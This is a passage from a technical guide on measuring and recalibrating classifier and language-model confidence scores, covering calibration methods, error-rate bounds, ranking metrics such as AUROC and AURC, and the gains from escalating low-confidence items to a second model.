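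Temperature scaling can correct only some kinds of miscalibration. It leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, and scores above 0.5 stay above it. If labels scored 0.70 are right 40% of the time, no temperature will fix that row. Platt scaling can, because *b* shifts every score. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can move each score separately, pooling neighbouring scores only to keep them in order.

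Jiang and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of gpt-oss-120b's stated confidence only to 0.142, while isotonic regression, which is more flexible, cut it to 0.008. By contrast, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling did at least as well as more flexible methods on image and document classifiers. A single factor corrected most of the error in those classifiers, which produced probabilities directly. There is less reason to expect one factor to correct stated confidence, which a model writes as text.

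In the invented example, isotonic regression would change 0.85 to 0.82 and 0.60 to 0.50 and leave the other scores unchanged. The ECE would fall to zero, but isotonic regression always gives an ECE of zero on the data used to fit it when the table has one row per new score. The team should therefore fit the rule on its development set and measure the result on other items.

When pooling ties two scores, a team can no longer set a threshold between them. In the variant with 18 errors at 0.99 and 40 at 0.95, isotonic regression would give all 1,400 items the same score, 1,342 ÷ 1,400 or 0.959. Little is lost here, because the labels scored 0.99 were not more accurate than those scored 0.95. But a reversal between two small rows may be due to chance, and then pooling discards a real distinction. A team can avoid this problem by using the recalibrated scores for reporting and the raw scores for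 routing.

#### When recalibration does change the ranking

With more than two labels, temperature scaling usually applies to the whole set of label probabilities, which can change how items rank by confidence. Suppose one item has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 for two labels, and another has 0.55 for one label and 0.15 for each of three others. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The first item's top score becomes 0.36 ÷ 0.52, or 0.69, and the second's becomes 0.3025 ÷ 0.37, or 0.82. The second item now ranks higher because each of its other labels had a low probability.

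In practice the effect seems to be small. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested Laya, a model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. Its probabilities were not extreme enough, and applying the best temperature, 0.469, raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.766 to 0.780. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also describes the gains from such reordering as small, and notes that methods that fit a separate correction for each class have consistently lowered AUROC.

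Fitting a separate rule for each task can also change the ranking in a pooled test. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, doing this raised the rank correlation between stated confidence and the score based on internal activations from 0.086 to 0.83, mostly because both scores became low on hard tasks and high on easy ones.

### Two denominators for high-confidence errors

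At a threshold of 0.95, the classifier in the example makes 58 high-confidence errors. These are 4.1% of the 1,400 accepted items, which is the selective risk, and 37% of all 156 errors, which is the share that never reaches the second stage. A policy can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. For example, if a team accepts nearly everything from a very accurate classifier, few accepted labels are wrong, but nearly all of the errors are accepted.

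The share of errors above the threshold is hard to interpret without the share of items above it. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the 70% of items above the threshold would contain about 70% of the errors. They contain 37%, so an accepted label is about half as likely to be wrong as an average label (37 ÷ 70 = 0.53). Dividing the error rate for accepted labels by the rate for all labels gives the same ratio (4.1% ÷ 7.8%).

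Raw counts of high-confidence errors can rank two models in the opposite order from their error rates. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) compared Laya with another model, Jev, at a threshold of 0.8. On MASSIVE, a set of requests to digital assistants, Laya made 27 high-confidence errors and Jev made 43. But Laya had only 89 items above the threshold and Jev had 735, so Laya's error rate was 30.3% and Jev's was 5.9%.

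Some studies divide the number of high-confidence errors by all items instead, as generalized risk does. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) defines a "High-Confidence Error Rate" as the share of *all* cases that the model got wrong with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, 15.0% for Perplexity AI and 31.7% for Meta AI. The error rate among high-confidence answers alone is at least as high as these figures. For example, if 80% of Meta AI's answers had a confidence of 9 or more, about 40% of those answers were wrong.

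When scores are as saturated as those of the seven small models that Cacioli tested, most errors have high scores almost regardless of how good the scores are. Suppose that a model is wrong on 40% of questions and puts only 8% of its scores below the ceiling. Even if all of those low-scored answers are wrong, they account for only 20% of the errors, and the other 80% have top scores. Every low score would correctly identify an error, but a headline about the model's high-confidence errors would make its scores sound worthless.

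### Top-confidence errors in a refusal-prediction test

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked each model to predict whether it would refuse a request and to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, then gave it the same request in a fresh conversation. GPT-5.2 made 900 predictions, covering 300 requests on topics such as weapons and fraud, along with reworded versions of them. Of these predictions, 100 were wrong, and 80% of the wrong ones had a confidence of 5. Gondil reads this as a sign of overconfidence.

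However, GPT-5.2 gave 87.0% of *all* its predictions a confidence of 5. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, about 87% of the errors would be expected at that level, slightly more than the actual 80%. Of the roughly 783 predictions with a confidence of 5, 80 were wrong (10.2%), compared with 20 of the other 117 (17.1%).

So the 80% figure does not show that errors were concentrated at high confidence. The more useful finding is that escalating by score would help only slightly. Escalating everything below 5 would send 13% of the predictions to a second stage and leave an error rate of 10.2% among the rest, compared with 11.1% for all predictions. This gain is also uncertain. If the predictions are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the 17.1% error rate below 5 runs from about 11% to 25%. It should be wider because the 900 predictions include reworded versions of the same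 requests.

Gondil's other results allow the same comparison for all four models. The study reports the share of errors directly only for GPT-5.2, but the others follow from its accuracy figures:

| Model | Predictions at confidence 5 | Errors at confidence 5 | Error rate at confidence 5 | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 34% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.2% | 34% | 3.6% | 7.0% |
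| GPT-5.2 | 87.0% | 80% | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.1% | 94% | 23.7% | 20.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the top confidence level about as often as GPT-5.2 did, but only a third of its errors were at that level. Llama's predictions were wrong 23.7% of the time at the top level and only about 6% of the time below it, so a policy that accepted its confident predictions would have a higher error rate than one that accepted predictions at random.

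Gondil concludes that routing needs good calibration and recommends recalibrating overconfident models such as GPT-5.2 first. But recalibration would leave the same predictions, including the same errors, at the top confidence level. For Llama, isotonic regression would probably merge most of the levels into one, which would at least stop a team from relying on them.

The count also depends on what the study treats as an error. Models often refuse only part of a request, and Gondil's main analysis counts these partial refusals as refusals. If only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8%, which means about 389 errors. Only 117 predictions are below confidence 5, so at least 272 of the 783 predictions at confidence 5 would be wrong, or more than a third.

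### When the test finds no errors

A small test may find no errors among the highest-scored items. *I Know What I Don't Know* (2026) describes a system that combines several pieces of evidence to label each item low, medium or high. In a test on 135 items, the paper reports "perfect accuracy" at a threshold of 0.9. The system accepted 69.6% of the items at that threshold, so it made no errors on 94 accepted items.

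To see what such a result can establish, suppose that the true error rate among accepted items is *u*. The chance that *n* independent items contain no errors is (1 − *u*)^*n*. The upper confidence bound at 95% is the value of *u* that makes this chance exactly 5%, because any higher rate would make an error-free sample even less likely:

(1 − *u*)^*n* = 0.05, so *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 94 items with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 3.1%, so the data are consistent with one accepted label in 32 being wrong. At the lower threshold of 0.8, the system accepted 118 items with one error, which gives an upper bound of 4.0%. The test therefore provides little evidence that the two thresholds differ in reliability.

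Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn against inferring from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. The "rule of three", a common shortcut, puts the bound at 3 ÷ *n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for more than 30 cases, to remind surgeons who reported complication rates of zero that the true rate could be higher.

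The formula also gives the number of items a team must check, without finding an error, to show that the rate is below a limit *L*. It is the smallest whole number that is at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *L*):

| Limit on the error rate | Items needed with no errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimum numbers, and a team that plans for exactly 299 items will probably need more. Even if the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of finding no errors in 299 items is only 22%. With one error, the team would need 473 items in total to show a rate below 1%.

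### When the test finds some errors

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to any number of errors. For *k* errors in *n* items, it is the error rate *u* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors is 5%:

sum over *i* from 0 to *k* of C(*n*, *i*) × *u*^*i* × (1 − *u*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. In Python, `scipy.stats.beta.ppf(0.95, k + 1, n - k)` returns the bound, which matches the zero-error formula when *k* = 0.

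| Errors | Accepted items | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 300 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 58 | 1,400 | 4.1% | 5.1% |

The last two rows are the 0.99 and 0.95 thresholds in the invented example. At 0.99, the observed error rate is 1.0%, but the true rate could be more than two and a half times as high. At 0.95, the 1,400 items give a much more precise estimate, but a team with a 5% limit could not yet claim to meet it.

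The 2.6% bound for the top row is lower than the 2.9% implied by that row's interval in the reliability table because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the bound allows the whole 5% on the side that matters for safety. The Clopper–Pearson bound is also conservative. If its assumptions hold, the true rate exceeds it at most 5% of the time, whereas the Wilson interval's coverage is only close to its stated level.

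The main assumptions are that the accepted items are independent random draws from the traffic the policy will handle, and that their reference labels are correct. If 40 of the 58 errors come from one template, the items are not independent and 5.1% is too low. The bound applies to the average error rate over all accepted items. If a sample of 299 error-free items includes only three from a rare class, the bound for that class alone is 63%. The 5% chance that the bound is wrong applies to a single threshold fixed in advance, so a team that computes bounds for several thresholds and picks the best needs a stricter procedure.

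## Measuring whether the score ranks errors last

A reliability table shows the accuracy at each score, but escalation depends on how well the score ranks the items. A team that knows how many items it can review, or how many errors it can tolerate, should measure the ranking at the corresponding point on the risk–coverage curve. Measures that average over all thresholds are useful for comparing scores before the team knows these limits.

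### Risk at a fixed coverage, and coverage at a fixed risk

Selective risk at a fixed coverage suits a team with a fixed number of reviewers. If the team in the invented example can review 600 of its 2,000 items, coverage is 70% and selective risk is 4.1%. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. Tied scores can make some of these coverages impossible to reach, as happens at 80% in the example.

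The same review budget can also be judged by the share of all errors it catches. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) reports this share for the items sent to analysts. In the example, the 600 lowest-scored items contain 98 of the 156 errors, or 63%. A random 600 would contain about 30% of them.

Coverage at a fixed risk, the largest share of items a team can accept while keeping selective risk within a limit, suits a team with an error limit. In the example it is 70% for a limit of 5% and 15% for a limit of 3%. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, call this the most natural measure when a limit is set, and show how choosing a model without it can go wrong. In their comparison of two image classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL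 was more accurate overall and had the better average over the whole risk–coverage curve, but its accepted labels were never more than 95% accurate, however few were accepted. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%, so a team that needed an error rate below 5% could have used only that model.

Coverage at a fixed risk is unstable in small tests, where a few answers can change it (*SIEVES*, 2026). It can be unstable even with 2,000 items. In the example, the risk at the 0.90 threshold is 5.3%, just above a 5% limit. In another 2,000 items from the same source, this risk would have a more than one-in-four chance of coming out below 5%, which would raise measured coverage from 70% to 87.5%.

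### AUROC step by step

To compute AUROC, the team pairs every right label with every wrong one. A pair earns 1 point if the right label has the higher score, half a point if the scores tie, and nothing otherwise. AUROC is the average number of points per pair. The example has 1,844 × 156 = 287,664 pairs, but the team doesn't have to list them. For each wrong label, it counts the right labels with a higher score and adds half of those with the same score:

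| Score | Wrong labels | Right labels with a higher score | Right labels with the same score | Points per wrong label | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 | 0 | 297 | 148.5 | 445.5 |
| 0.95 | 55 | 297 | 1,045 | 819.5 | 45,072.5 |
| 0.90 | 35 | 1,342 | 315 | 1,499.5 | 52,482.5 |
| 0.85 | 27 | 1,657 | 123 | 1,718.5 | 46,399.5 |
| 0.70 | 21 | 1,780 | 49 | 1,804.5 | 37,894.5 |
| 0.60 | 15 | 1,829 | 15 | 1,836.5 | 27,547.5 |
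| Total | 156 | | | | 209,842 |

AUROC is 209,842 ÷ 287,664, or 0.73. In Python, scikit-learn's `roc_auc_score(is_right, score)` gives the same result. Some papers, including *ShiftGuard*, treat the errors as the class to detect and rank items by uncertainty instead of confidence, which doesn't change the value.

The ties at 0.95 account for more than a third of the missing points. Breaking them with token probability, as described earlier, raises AUROC only from 0.73 to 0.77 but raises coverage at a 3% limit from 15% to 50%. A small gain in AUROC can therefore make a large practical difference if it comes near the threshold the team needs.

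### What AUROC can hide

Two scores with the same AUROC can also differ greatly at a given threshold. Suppose a classifier labels ten items and gets two wrong. Two scores each rank the items from most to least confident. Score A puts the errors in 3rd and 10th place, and score B puts them in 6th and 7th. Pairing each right label with each wrong one gives 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. With score A, two right labels rank above the first error and eight above the second. With score B, five rank above each error. Both scores therefore rank the right label higher in 10 of the 16 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.625.

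| Coverage | Risk with score A | Risk with score B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 5 (20%) | 0 in 5 (0%) |
| 80% | 1 in 8 (12.5%) | 2 in 8 (25%) |

A team that accepts half of the items should choose B, and a team that accepts 80% should choose A. *Resolving power* (2023) notes more generally that AUROC can hide local differences in performance.

AUROC is even less suitable for comparing systems of different accuracy, because making more mistakes can raise it. Suppose a second classifier is identical to the one in the example except that it also misclassifies every item scored 0.70 or 0.60. Its accuracy is 89.0%, down from 92.2%. The two classifiers have the same coverage and risk at thresholds of 0.85 and above, and the second is worse below that. But the second has a higher AUROC, 0.82 against 0.73, because its 64 additional errors are all at the bottom of the ranking, where they are easy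 to detect.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, used the same construction on a real image classifier. They counted 300 of its 10,000 predictions as wrong, choosing them from the least confident correct ones. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, while AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981. The reason, according to *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020), is that each model makes its own mistakes, so each AUROC measures success at a different detection problem.

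Galil and colleagues prefer AUROC for comparing models of different accuracy because they want to measure the ranking separately from the labels. They imagine two stock-picking models. The first is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. The second is right only 40% of the time, but it gives 0.6 to every right prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one. The second has a perfect AUROC, and an investor could use its scores to avoid every bad trade. Someone designing confidence scores would want to know that, but a team that can tolerate 5% errors would choose the first model and accept all its labels, since with the second it would escalate 60% of them.

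A team should use AUROC only to compare scores attached to the same labels. The label chosen by agreement across samples may differ from the label a single run gives, and a prompt that asks for confidence may also change the labels. If the labels differ, the team is comparing two systems and should compare their risk at the same coverage.

### The area under the risk–coverage curve

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) takes both the labels and the ranking into account. It is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. For *N* items ranked from highest score to lowest:

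AURC = (1 ÷ *N*) × sum over *k* from 1 to *N* of (errors among the top *k* items ÷ *k*)

For tied items, *ShiftGuard* and Herzog and colleagues use the risk expected if the items were in random order. This gives an AURC of 0.036 in the example, compared with 0.042 if the curve were drawn in steps. The second classifier, which has 64 extra errors, has a slightly worse AURC of 0.037, so AURC, unlike AUROC, ranks the two classifiers correctly.

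Many papers report excess AURC (E-AURC), which is AURC minus the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same labels would have. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of accuracy, but it can make a worse classifier look better, as AUROC can. E-AURC is 0.033 for the classifier in the example and 0.031 for the worse one, and lower values are better. Ding and colleagues reject E-AURC for this reason. Galil and colleagues also found that it still depends on accuracy.

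Areas from different papers are hard to compare because papers calculate them differently. *Operadic consistency* (2026), a study of reasoning failures in language models, reports the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, where higher is better. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) also reports this area but leaves out coverages below 10%.

### The case against AURC

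An error at the top of the ranking counts towards the risk at every coverage, and most when few items have been accepted. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that, in a large sample, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the error rate with each error multiplied by −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of items with a lower score.

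Traub and colleagues argue that this gives far too much weight to errors with the highest scores. They average generalized risk instead, because it measures the chance that any incoming item ends up as an undetected error. The result is the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), in which an error's weight is simply *G*:

| Share of items scored below the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
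|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

AURC weights an error scored as more confident than 99% of the items almost seven times as heavily as an error in the middle of the ranking, while AUGRC weights it about twice as heavily.

AUGRC can be computed from accuracy (acc) and AUROC alone:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

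For the example, AUGRC is 0.271 × 0.922 × 0.078 + ½ × 0.078² = 0.0195 + 0.0030, or about 0.022. Averaged over all coverages, about 2.2% of all items would be errors that never reach a second stage. Improving either accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always improves AUGRC, which isn't true of AURC. Traub and colleagues give a made-up case with 20 predictions in which the system with lower accuracy and lower AUROC gets the better AURC, because the other system has one error near the top of its confidence ranking.

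The same reversal occurred with two real scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The better system had 446 errors, but four of them had such high scores that they raised its selective risk enough to give it the worse AURC. The highest-scoring errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

The researchers then ranked 13 confidence scores by both measures on six image datasets, none of which involved a language model. The top three differed between the measures on five of the six datasets. Some methods had been tuned separately for each measure, which could explain part of the difference, but on CIFAR-10 one score still moved from eighth place to third with the same tuning for both. The researchers also report that the rankings were statistically stable over 500 bootstrap resamples. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their test treats each resample as a new observation,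 so drawing more resamples could make almost any difference significant.

### When AURC is still the better choice

If a moderation team accepts the 20% of labels with the highest scores and reviews the rest, it should worry most about errors in that 20%, and AURC gives those errors the most weight. Herzog and colleagues considered AUGRC for their malware classifiers but kept E-AURC as their main measure for this reason. They also found that the two measures ranked their methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Their choice reflects different priorities from those of Traub and colleagues and doesn't dispute their mathematics. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* also describes AUGRC as a way to reduce the bias towards low coverage, without disputing it.

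When a team compares several scores for the same labels, accuracy is fixed, so by the formula AUGRC always ranks the scores in the same order as AUROC and adds nothing to the comparison. In the ten-item example, AUGRC is the same for scores A and B. AURC is better for B (0.11 against 0.15) because A has an error in third place, but A is the better choice for the team that accepts 80%.

A team that knows roughly which coverages it might use can avoid the problem by averaging the risk over only those coverages, an option Galil and colleagues define. If a team uses AURC, it has an extra reason to recheck the labels of its high-confidence errors, since a few of these errors can determine the result.

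These measures normally treat every error as equally harmful. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical risk–coverage curves, and so identical AURCs, even if one makes much more harmful mistakes. If missing a threat is ten times as bad as flagging a harmless post, the team can count each missed threat as ten errors when computing the risk.

### Baselines

None of these numbers means much without a comparison. Random escalation shows what a useless score would achieve, and a perfect ranking, with every right label above every wrong one, shows the best result possible without changing the labels:

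| Measure | Random escalation | Score in the example | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at 70% coverage | 7.8% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Coverage at 5% risk | 0% | 70% | 97% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| AURC | 0.078 | 0.036 | 0.003 |
| AUGRC | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.003 |

An accurate classifier gets a low AURC even with random confidence scores, so the example's AURC of 0.036 doesn't by itself show that its confidence scores rank errors well. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) rescales AURC so that a perfect ranking gets 0 and random rejection gets 1. The example gets 0.44 on this scale, so its confidence scores close just over half of the gap between random rejection and a perfect ranking.

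A third baseline is a feature that is easy to compute and needs no confidence score, such as input length. Suppose the 600 longest items in the example contain 70 errors. Escalating them leaves 86 errors among 1,400 accepted labels, a risk of 6.1%. This reduction in risk is nearly half of what the confidence score achieves. If length did as well as the score, the team would have no reason to use the score.

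Such features can work better than the model's own confidence. The model that Jürgens and colleagues tested identifies a molecule from its mass spectrum by ranking a list of candidates, and longer lists make the task harder. When success meant having the right molecule anywhere in the top 20, using list length as the score gave a rescaled AURC of 0.390, better than the 0.498 for the model's confidence. When the right molecule had to come first, confidence did better, with 0.366 against 0.548 for list length.

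### Testing whether one score is better than another

A difference between two scores on one test set may be due to chance. The paired bootstrap estimates how much it could vary:

1. Resample the test items with replacement, in whole groups if they are dependent, as in the block bootstrap.
2. Compute the chosen measure for both scores on these same items, and subtract one result from the other.
3. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

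Each round must test both scores on the same items, because a resample with many hard items tends to lower both results. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (2024), which compares models for eye scans, notes that this makes results from the same resamples dependent on each other. Subtracting one score's result from the other's within each round cancels the variation they share.

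In the example, breaking the ties at 0.95 with token probability raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.77. Both scores were tested on the same items, and the paired interval for the difference runs from about 0.025 to 0.055, well above zero. Separate 95% intervals would overlap, at about 0.69 to 0.77 for the original score and 0.73 to 0.81 for the new one, and might lead the team to conclude that the improvement could be chance. If the two scores had been tested on separate sets of 2,000 items, the interval for the difference would be about −0.01 to 0.09, and the team could not tell whether the new score was better.

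The team should resample whatever it wants to generalise over. *Operadic consistency* reports intervals for paired differences in AUROC from 2,000 resamples, but it resamples language models instead of questions, so its intervals show how much a result might vary between models. A team that has already chosen its model needs to know how the result would vary with new inputs, so it should resample inputs.

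## Whether the second stage corrects the errors it receives

A good confidence score can be used to route errors to the second stage, but the second stage still has to correct them. The gain from escalation is the second stage's accuracy minus the classifier's accuracy, both measured on only the escalated items.

At a threshold of 0.95, the team in the invented example escalates 600 items. The classifier labelled 98 of them wrongly, so its accuracy on them is 83.7%. If reviewers are wrong on 3% of these items, 18 errors remain and accuracy rises by 13.3 percentage points. If they are wrong on 12%, 72 errors remain and accuracy rises by only 4.3 points. In that case, they would check 600 items to reduce the number of errors by 26, and the error rate over all 2,000 items would fall from 7.8% to 6.5%.

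### Running both stages on every test item

To measure the gain, the team runs both stages on every test item and compares each label with the reference label. For the reviewers who are wrong on 12% of the escalated items, the result might be:

| Escalated items | Second stage right | Second stage wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 468 | 34 |
| Classifier wrong | 60 | 38 |

The second stage corrects 60 of the classifier's errors but changes 34 correct labels to wrong ones, for a net gain of 26 correct labels. If the team checked only the items the classifier got wrong, it would count the 60 corrections and miss the 34 new errors.

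If the team also runs the second stage on the accepted items, it can measure the gain at any threshold, how well random escalation would do, and how accurate the second stage would be on its own. When the second stage is a person, labelling everything may cost too much, so the team can use a random sample of the high-scored items instead of all of them.

The reference labels have to come from someone other than the reviewers being tested, such as a panel that takes more time over each item. If a reviewer's decision is also used as the reference label, the reviewer's measured accuracy is 100% by definition.

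### Three model pairs on the same decisions

Burleigh ran this kind of test on the 2,100 Khan Academy decisions. Each of three small models labelled every decision and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. A larger model from the same company also labelled every decision, without seeing the small model's answer.

The study measures agreement with the expert majority by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Plain accuracy would overstate performance because the students failed to meet the criterion in 75% of the decisions, so a classifier that always answered "not met" would be 75% accurate but have a kappa of 0.

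For each pair, Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. If no threshold did, Burleigh chose the one with the highest kappa.

| | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Haiku 4.5 | 5.4-nano | 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Large model | Opus 4.6 | 5.4 | 3.1 Pro |
| AUROC of the small model's score | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Distinct scores | 13 | 36 | 3 |
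| Threshold | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Decisions escalated | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Kappa, small model alone | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Kappa, large model alone | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Kappa, both stages together | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| 95% interval for the difference from the large model | −0.039 to 0.005 | −0.020 to 0.005 | −0.042 to −0.010 |
| Saving compared with the large model alone | 76% | 49% | 81% |

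The Claude pair did best. It escalated only 139 decisions and came close to the large model's kappa at about a quarter of the cost. The interval for the difference includes zero, so Burleigh found no detectable loss. But Haiku alone had a kappa only 0.036 below Opus's, and the interval extends down to −0.039, which makes it too wide to show how much of that gap escalation closed. The point estimates suggest it closed about half.

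The Gemini pair had a detectable loss. Its confidence score took only three distinct values, and no threshold brought the pair within 0.02 of the large model. Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence score is the limiting factor. The figures support this only in part, because the Gemini pair closed about 60% of the gap between its two models, slightly more than the Claude pair did. The Gemini gap was twice as large as the Claude gap, which made the remaining loss easier to detect. The clearer disadvantage of the Gemini score is that a team unhappy with the result had no better threshold to choose.

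GPT-5.4-nano ranked its decisions fairly well but stated low confidence even when it was right, so the chosen threshold escalated almost half of them. The pair's kappa was within 0.007 of GPT-5.4's, but GPT-5.4 had a lower kappa than Haiku did on its own. The GPT pair cost about $3.54 per 1,000 decisions at the study's prices, and Haiku cost $1.64. A team should therefore compare a two-stage policy with the best single model available at the same cost, as well as with the large model in the pair.

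On the escalated decisions alone, both models did much worse than usual:

| Pair | Decisions escalated | Kappa, small model | Kappa, large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 139 | 0.211 | 0.471 |
| GPT | 990 | 0.502 | 0.669 |
| Gemini | 263 | 0.250 | 0.513 |

Escalation helped, since the large model improved on the small one in every pair. But the large models' kappas on all decisions, 0.77 to 0.82, would have poorly predicted how they did on the escalated ones.

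Some of the remaining disagreement may have no correct resolution. The AUROC of Haiku's score was 0.876 on decisions where the expert annotators were unanimous and 0.620 on the 213 where they had split two to one. The AUROC fell from 0.778 to 0.595 for GPT-5.4-nano and from 0.720 to 0.512, close to chance, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Low scores helped to identify these ambiguous decisions but were a poor guide to which of them the small model had got wrong. A larger model can't reliably fix such decisions either, since three other experts might have reached a different majority. Clarifying the rubric would probably help more than a better second stage.

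Escalation also adds delay because an escalated item waits for both models in turn. This matters in a live service where a student is waiting. The Claude pair's median response time was 61% lower than the large model's, but the pair's slowest 5% of responses took more than 8.2 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds for Haiku alone.

### When both stages fail on the same items

Escalating an item achieves nothing if the second stage repeats the first stage's mistake. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) paired small open-weight models with larger ones from the same family and tested them in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Their confidence score was the gap between the two highest label probabilities. Besides accuracy, they measured how well a low score identified correctable errors, meaning items the small model got wrong and the larger one got right. An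 AUROC of 0.5 on this measure means low-scored items are no more likely than others to benefit from escalation.

| Task | Accuracy of larger models | Both models wrong | AUROC for correctable errors | Gain over random escalation of half the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 83% to 86% | 11% to 12% | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 points |
| Reading comprehension | 63% to 74% | 21% to 28% | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 points |
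| Knowledge and reasoning | 24% to 29% | 64% to 67% | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 points |

On the knowledge questions, choosing items by confidence was hardly better than choosing them at random. The larger models could have corrected more errors, since escalating the best possible half of the questions would have given an accuracy of 33% to 36%, compared with 20% to 25% when the half was chosen by confidence. But many of those errors had high confidence scores. Even in the fifth of questions where the small models were most confident, they were wrong on 63% to 86%, and the larger models corrected only 16% to 22% of these errors.

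The larger models also introduced mistakes. For the Qwen3 pair, the reported accuracies imply that the larger model corrected the small model's answer on about 15% of the knowledge questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on about 7%.

The models in this study had between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and nobody would deploy a second stage that is right on only a quarter of its items. The result on topic classification, the task most like ordinary labelling, is more encouraging. Still, the difference between tasks shows that a team can't assume a gain on one task will carry over to another, even with the same pair of models.

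A stronger second model can still share the first model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Choosing a second model from another developer should therefore help, though less if both models are very accurate.

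*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of how shared errors can reduce accuracy. When models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. When there are only two labels, two models that are both wrong always agree, so a second model's agreement doesn't prove that the label is right.

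### Why a high AUROC can bring a small gain

A score may be low because the classifier in particular is likely to be wrong, or because the item is hard for any model. Only in the first case does escalation help much. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula that separates the two. For two stages and a score without ties, the gain in accuracy over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates, is:

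average gain = *a*₁ × (1 − *a*₁) × (AUROC₁ − 0.5) − *a*₂ × (1 − *a*₂) × (AUROC₂ − 0.5)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the accuracies of the classifier and the second stage on all items. AUROC₁ is the ordinary AUROC of the classifier's score, and AUROC₂ is how well the same score ranks the second stage's right labels above its wrong ones. If the score mostly reflects how hard an item is for both stages, AUROC₂ is high too, and the second term cancels much of the first.

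In the invented example, *a*₁ is 0.922 and AUROC₁ is 0.73. Suppose a second model would be right on 95% of all items. If the classifier's score is unrelated to the second model's errors, AUROC₂ is 0.5 and the average gain is about 1.7 points. If AUROC₂ is 0.7, the gain falls to 0.7 points, although the classifier and its score are unchanged.

Bouchard tested the effect with simulated scores that all had an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting the first model's errors. On a set of maths problems, escalating by scores that reflected only the first model's correctness gained 3.9 points over random escalation. Escalating by scores that mostly reflected difficulty shared with the later models did 1.1 points worse than random, because the later models couldn't solve many of the escalated problems either.

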